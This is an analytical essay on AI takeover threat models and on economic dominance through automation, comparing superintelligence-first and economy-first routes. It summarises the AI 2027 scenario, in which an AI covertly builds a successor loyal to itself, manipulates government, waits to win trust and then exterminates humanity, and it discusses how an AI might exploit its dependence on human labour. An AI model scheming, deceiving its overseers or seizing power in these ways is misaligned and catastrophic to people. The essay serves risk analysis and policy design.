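He also expects weaker AI systems to kill more people during a takeover, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. But an AI might spare people because it needed human allies for a while, and a shortage of robots would give it more reason to do so.

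### The takeover in AI 2027

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* shows how these outcomes could follow one another. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that researchers at OpenBrain suspect their best AI, Agent-4, of working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of the company.

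In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 is advising the most powerful people in Washington within weeks. It gains influence through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and its advice is excellent. According to AI 2027, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

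In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI Agent-5 could attempt a coup before the robot build-up starts, but people might still "pull the plug", so it decides to work through the existing government. People later willingly pay for the robot factories and help build them.

In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a single new one that is supposed to serve everyone but actually serves the two old systems. By then it could easily overpower humanity, but it waits to make sure of success, and people trust it more with each quiet week. In early 2030 it starts building in areas that people had kept for themselves, and after about three months it decides that people are in the way. It kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. In a short summary of *AI 2027*, the AI attacks once it has enough robots.

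The AI in this story behaves as the necessity argument predicts. It holds back for about two and a half years after people have lost control, but this saves nobody. For much of 2028 it still needs huge numbers of human workers, who could stop it by walking out. They stay because the pay is extraordinary and nothing seems wrong.

A story can show that such a takeover makes sense, but not that it is likely. This one depends on several things that favor the AI, including a close vote and a president who turns down China's offer of a pause. In the other ending, OpenBrain goes back to an AI that it can monitor, and people stay in charge. Both endings start from the same committee meeting, with the same number of robots in the world, and differ in whether people act on the warning.

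While robots are scarce, AI can't continue without human work, so people could stop a takeover by refusing to do that work. They would have to realize that something is wrong, agree on what to do and be able to manage without the AI. That last condition could become harder to meet as automation spreads. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people to restore services after an attack.

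### Would slower robotics make people safer?

Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 but robots can't replace human workers until 2040. During those ten years, an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself. Researchers could use the time to study its goals, and companies could retrain or replace it. If it tried to become independent of human workers sooner, it would need mines and factories that people could inspect.

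Waiting for robots would be risky for the AI too. If it expected its owner to replace it within a year, it couldn't wait ten years for them. It might give up, offer people a deal or try something desperate. Greenblatt thinks impatient AI systems would be less likely to take over and more likely to accept deals. Slow robotics makes a successful extinction plan less likely, but a weak AI might still kill a lot of people in a failed attempt.

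Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different concern, that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots there will be for it to control. Some people see this as a reason not to pause AI development, since robots and autonomous weapons would accumulate during the pause. Denain and Rivière estimate that a jump in demand at the end of 2027 could plausibly raise yearly production of humanoid robots 25- to 50-fold within three years.

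This is an argument against slowing AI while robotics continues at full speed, not against slowing robotics. The danger depends on how many capable machines exist when AI becomes able to take them over, and slower robotics would reduce that number whenever that happened. A pause in AI would probably slow robotics too, because robots increasingly rely on the same kinds of model. But the robots already built would remain, and they could get better software overnight. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

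Autonomous weapons may matter more than household robots. These robots would make poor soldiers, but an armed drone that chooses its own targets is already a weapon, and an army would maintain it. If generals handed such weapons to AI during a war, it might be able to rule by force decades before robot hands were good enough for it to run a mine or a chip plant.

Slower robotics would probably give people considerable protection against extinction, and some protection against rule by force if armies also held back. It would do little to stop an AI from gaining control of institutions.

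Governments could also make robots harder to misuse without stopping their development. Vermeer and colleagues suggest several possible rules:

- Robots could receive software updates only by cable, at authorized charging stations.
- They could ignore wireless signals from anyone except an authorized controller.
- Their control systems could use narrow AI made for a particular job, instead of AI that can do any intellectual task.
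- Civilian robots couldn't carry weapons.

They also favor specialized machines, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. If Cotra is right that general-purpose robots will take over the odd jobs in AI's supply chain, favoring specialized ones would keep AI dependent on people for longer. But the most useful robots are often the most dangerous, and Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, broad restrictions that wouldn't risk economic harm. Inspectors might also struggle to check millions of machines.

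These rules would work best against an outsider trying to hijack the robots. They would help much less in the AI 2027 scenario, where people put the AI in charge of the factories.

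## How each route changes who gains power and how much warning there is

Even AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could leave one country, or a handful of people, in charge of everyone else. On the superintelligence-first route, the country with the best AI could take control while robots are still scarce everywhere. On the economy-first route, AI improves only as fast as people build chip plants and power stations, which favors countries that are good at building.

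The value of a head start depends on how fast an automated economy grows. Binder points out that if it doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If two countries each have an output of 100, and one automates in 2035 and the other in 2037, then by 2037 the first produces 400 while the second still produces about 100. If output doubled every six months, the gap would be sixteenfold.

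Starting size also matters. A country with four times its rival's industry could automate two years later and still catch up. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, and to need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with enough robots could have more firepower than a far more populous country without them.

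### Why a leader might keep pulling away

In this example, the leader's relative advantage stops growing in 2037, because both countries then double every year and the leader stays four times as large. Likewise, under ordinary growth, if the US economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same steady rate, the US economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

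In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether automation could end this stability. A country that outgrew all the others combined could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

An automated economy might grow faster as it gets larger, because it can spend its output on more robots and more AI researchers. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

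Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If two isolated countries have outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.1, the larger starts out growing at 20% a year and the smaller at 10%. After four years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, so the leader is six times as large. Six months later it is 11 times as large. The formula gives the leader infinite output after five years, so it must stop being accurate before then, but the gap could already be enormous.

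Real countries trade, so they share in each other's growth. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, and the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already produce that much.

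Davidson thinks the United States could also get there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The comparison makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, because a 25% share can't rise eightfold.

Leaving the world market would be expensive. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography machines. Davidson imagines every country losing two thirds of its output for a while. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that in about 19 months. Equal losses would leave the countries' relative sizes unchanged, but the United States could lose much more than its rivals if ASML's machines went to them instead.

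A bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### How fast would other countries copy the leader?

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy what the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States while adopting existing technology. A country can buy a foreign robot and take it apart. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computing time, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build.

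To stop the copying, a government would have to keep its companies from selling abroad. They would have strong reasons to sell, because most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory. Those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. Such an effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also try.

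A shortage of robots makes this kind of dominance harder. As long as AI needs human workers and existing factories, the countries that have them can ask for a share of the output. They lose that bargaining power once the leader has enough robots of its own.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, told Davidson that ideas would leak too slowly to help the followers. If superintelligence made technology advance 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers would still need months to understand and copy a new machine, by which time it would be obsolete. Spies would also find fewer people to recruit, because AI systems would hold most of the secrets.

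Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the best would be hopelessly outclassed during a software-only intelligence explosion. Davidson found this plausible, but pointed out that software improvements must run out eventually. The followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and could catch up if the industrial explosion still had years to go.

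So the disagreement is largely about how much the leader could build in those six months. If the United States had a quarter of the world's physical capital and the rest of the world's didn't grow, American capital would have to triple in six months to match it. That means doubling every 3.8 months, slightly faster than Binder's most optimistic estimate. A company would have to grow much faster. In Davidson's example, a company with $1 trillion of physical capital has nine months to overtake the other $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month, and Davidson thinks it probably wouldn't.

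Kokotajlo thinks AI might invent something like nanotechnology within months, which would make such speeds possible. But according to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, even he expects robots and infrastructure to be the main limit on AI's influence once human-level AI exists in data centers.

Economic size also doesn't give a country control over a rival with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson agreed that the analysis should have covered this, but thinks a country that far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. A fourfold lead in production seems unlikely to be enough for that.

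### RAND's simulations

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma models when a temporary lead becomes permanent. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Copying tends to close each gap, but each gap can also widen the others. Better AI spreads through the economy faster, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

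When hardware is plentiful, the main part of the model is

change in AI gap = a × (AI gap) + b × (gap in use)

change in gap in use = c × (AI gap) + d × (gap in use)

The numbers a and d are negative if each gap would close by itself. If both are −0.2 a year, the lead still grows without limit when b × c is more than 0.04, for example when b and c are both 0.3. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. An intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive a, meaning a lead in AI widens by itself.

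Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with randomly chosen inputs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of them, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. In about a fifth, the follower was on course to catch up. In the rest, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

These percentages are poor estimates of what will happen, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. The value of a was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five eighths of the simulations included an intelligence explosion from the start. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. About 78% of them reached such a gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. That difference is more informative than the overall total, and it suggests that a lead in AI matters most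 if AI can speed up its own improvement.

However, the model assumes that AI can replace people in every job, and its hardware consists of things like chips, data centers and power supplies, so it doesn't account for a shortage of robots. On the superintelligence-first route, this leaves out the years when AI can do the thinking but not the physical work, which is when a rival with more factories would have its best chance.

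### Ahead in factories, behind in AI

China is the obvious example of such a rival, since its companies make nearly all the world's humanoid robots. Jiang Lei, chief scientist at a humanoid robotics center in Shanghai, says China leads the United States in manufacturing, datasets and places to train robots, but trails in large AI models and computing power (Zhang 2026, *China's humanoid robot makers eye global expansion*). Jiang has an interest in praising the industry, but the shipment figures support the claim about manufacturing.

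Suppose the United States develops AI that can run factories one year before China, and China has twice the industrial base. If each country's industry doubles every year once it has this AI, the American head start is just enough to draw level with China. Construction times could easily decide which country leads. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, a robot factory could take over a year longer to build in most Western countries than in China, which would cancel the American head start.

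In a shorter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma suggests that China's ability to build and deploy on a large scale could give it an advantage without the best AI models. Export controls that keep those models out of China might therefore not be enough. The simulations only weakly support this idea, since the leader reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion in just 82 of 4,000. But a country could win a war with a much smaller advantage.

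In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and could become industrially dominant even if another country reached human-level AI first. Such a state might benefit from being able to hold down consumption and reinvest more. At the growth rates in Binder's model, an economy that reinvested everything would grow to 32 times its original size in five years, compared with eight times if it reinvested half.

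Comparisons of countries' rail freight, energy use, steel production and manufacturing suggest that autocracies may industrialize faster than democracies. But American factories converted to weapons production very quickly in the Second World War, so a democracy can also move fast if its voters are frightened enough. The difference might matter most in peacetime, when a democratic government would find it harder than an autocracy to override local objections to a new power station.

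Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology. Output has recently doubled about every 30 years, so this would be a reasonable guess if the economy grew in the usual way. It is a poor guess if the economy grows by copying its existing machines, because it might then have twice as many drones as its rival but no better ones.

### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

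Binder also worries about power within countries. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder thinks this need has kept rulers accountable. Rulers funded by oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in the same position. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and add that states also depend on citizens for their legal systems.

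Oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman are better evidence that people would lose political influence in an AI-driven economy than that they would become poor. Their citizens have little say in government, but their governments have spent a lot of oil money on public services and jobs. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil.

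Retired people are another counterexample. Most of them don't work or serve in the army, yet politicians try hard to please them because they vote. But votes matter only because officials, police officers and soldiers act on the result. A ruler who had replaced these people with obedient machines could ignore an election. Robots that replace soldiers are therefore a greater danger to democracy than AI that replaces taxpayers.

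Even dictators need the support of party officials, military officers and other insiders, who may otherwise stage a coup (Fortune, 2026). A ruler with a robot army would still need the loyalty of whoever could give the robots orders. That might be only a few people, and they wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else. According to Fortune, opening the economy has sometimes made autocracies more violent, partly because insiders feared losing influence to a new business class.

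Citizens would lose their leverage in a different order on each route. If superintelligence comes first, office workers could stop being useful to the state within a year or two, while soldiers, electricians and truck drivers would remain essential and could still strike or disobey until robots replaced them. If the AI-driven economy comes first, jobs would disappear in one industry after another, and the government would need voters for longer, giving them more time to demand new laws.

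### What outsiders could see in time

On the economy-first route, much of the warning would be public. Employment and tax figures would show AI replacing workers. Rival governments could count new factories and power stations in satellite photographs, and suppliers would notice a rush of orders for gears and motors.

People might still misread the signs. A government could blame job losses on a recession, for example, and robot factories don't look threatening when they make robots for warehouses. People might also tolerate each step because it is small.

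A software-only intelligence explosion would leave fewer traces, because most of it could happen in data centers a company already had. METR was able to look inside Anthropic only because the company allowed it, and it published its results 85 days after the study began. Those 85 days are almost a third of the nine months that AI 2027 puts between the superhuman coder and superintelligence.

Even then, outsiders would have some clues, such as how much electricity a company used, how many chips it bought and whether its new models were improving unusually fast. But if a company kept its best models to itself, the public would learn about the jump only when the company or its AI began to act on it.

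Other countries would still have some time to respond if the industrial explosion began later and more slowly, as Davidson and Hadshar expect in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). A rival could see new factories and power stations being built and start its own program, sabotage the leader's or negotiate. The delay would help less against an AI that already controlled the government, because the takeover would have happened months before the factories appeared.

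Sytsma recommends watching the feedback loops as well as the abilities of the newest models. That means measuring how fast AI spreads through the economy, how much of the extra income goes into hardware, and how much the models improve with wider use. Governments could get much of the hardware information from companies' accounts, but they would need access to the AI companies themselves to find out how much the models improve with use.

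### Which measures work on which route

| Measure | If superintelligence comes first | If the economy comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI chips | Slow the software loop, if research needs many experiments | Slow AI progress and automation together |
| Slower AI research | Delays the decisive step directly | Has less effect, because growth comes mostly from wider use of AI |
| Robot permits and limits on parts | Delay the build-out after superintelligence arrives | Slow automation, and later AI progress too |
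| Limits on autonomous weapons | Keep the AI leader dependent on soldiers | Do the same, with more time to reach an agreement |

Sytsma tests two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader is five times as rich. The stronger one, full-stack denial, combines tight limits on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's supply chains and construction. Its toughest form prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting much earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. The other policy, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. It prevented at most 19% of the gaps without an intelligence explosion and fewer than 1% of those with one.

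Even these results may be optimistic, because the simulations don't test whether a country with a fifth of its rival's income could enforce such limits. It could do so only if it controlled something the leader needed. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, and China controls the supply of the rare-earth magnets in robots' motors. Each side can therefore slow the other, which might hold back both routes if neither found a substitute for what the other controls.

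Governments can act quickly on software. Binder notes that in 2026 the United States temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Export controls keep a model away from rivals, but they don't slow the company's own research. They also reduce copying, which Davidson thinks would stop one country from outgrowing the rest, so they may add to that danger while protecting against another. Limiting the pace of research inside the leading companies would avoid that problem, but other countries would want proof that the companies were obeying the limit.

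Robot permits are easier to check because inspectors can visit a factory, but companies could also avoid them more easily by moving to a state or country that allowed the robots. Binder points out that even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots. Limits on autonomous weapons might last longer than a ban on robots, because a country could accept the limits and still get rich from automated factories. But an army that suspected its rival of breaking the limits would have little reason to follow them.

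*Position* proposes a token tax to preserve citizens' leverage. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process, so the tax would rise with the use of AI. The paper recommends that governments adopt such taxes while they still have reasons to look after their citizens. The tax would suit the economy-first route, where AI is widely used before people lose their influence. If superintelligence came first, a government might have only a year or two to pass the law. A tax also can't restore the bargaining power that people lose when nobody needs their work. It would give the government money to spend on them, but they would still need a way to make the government spend it on them.
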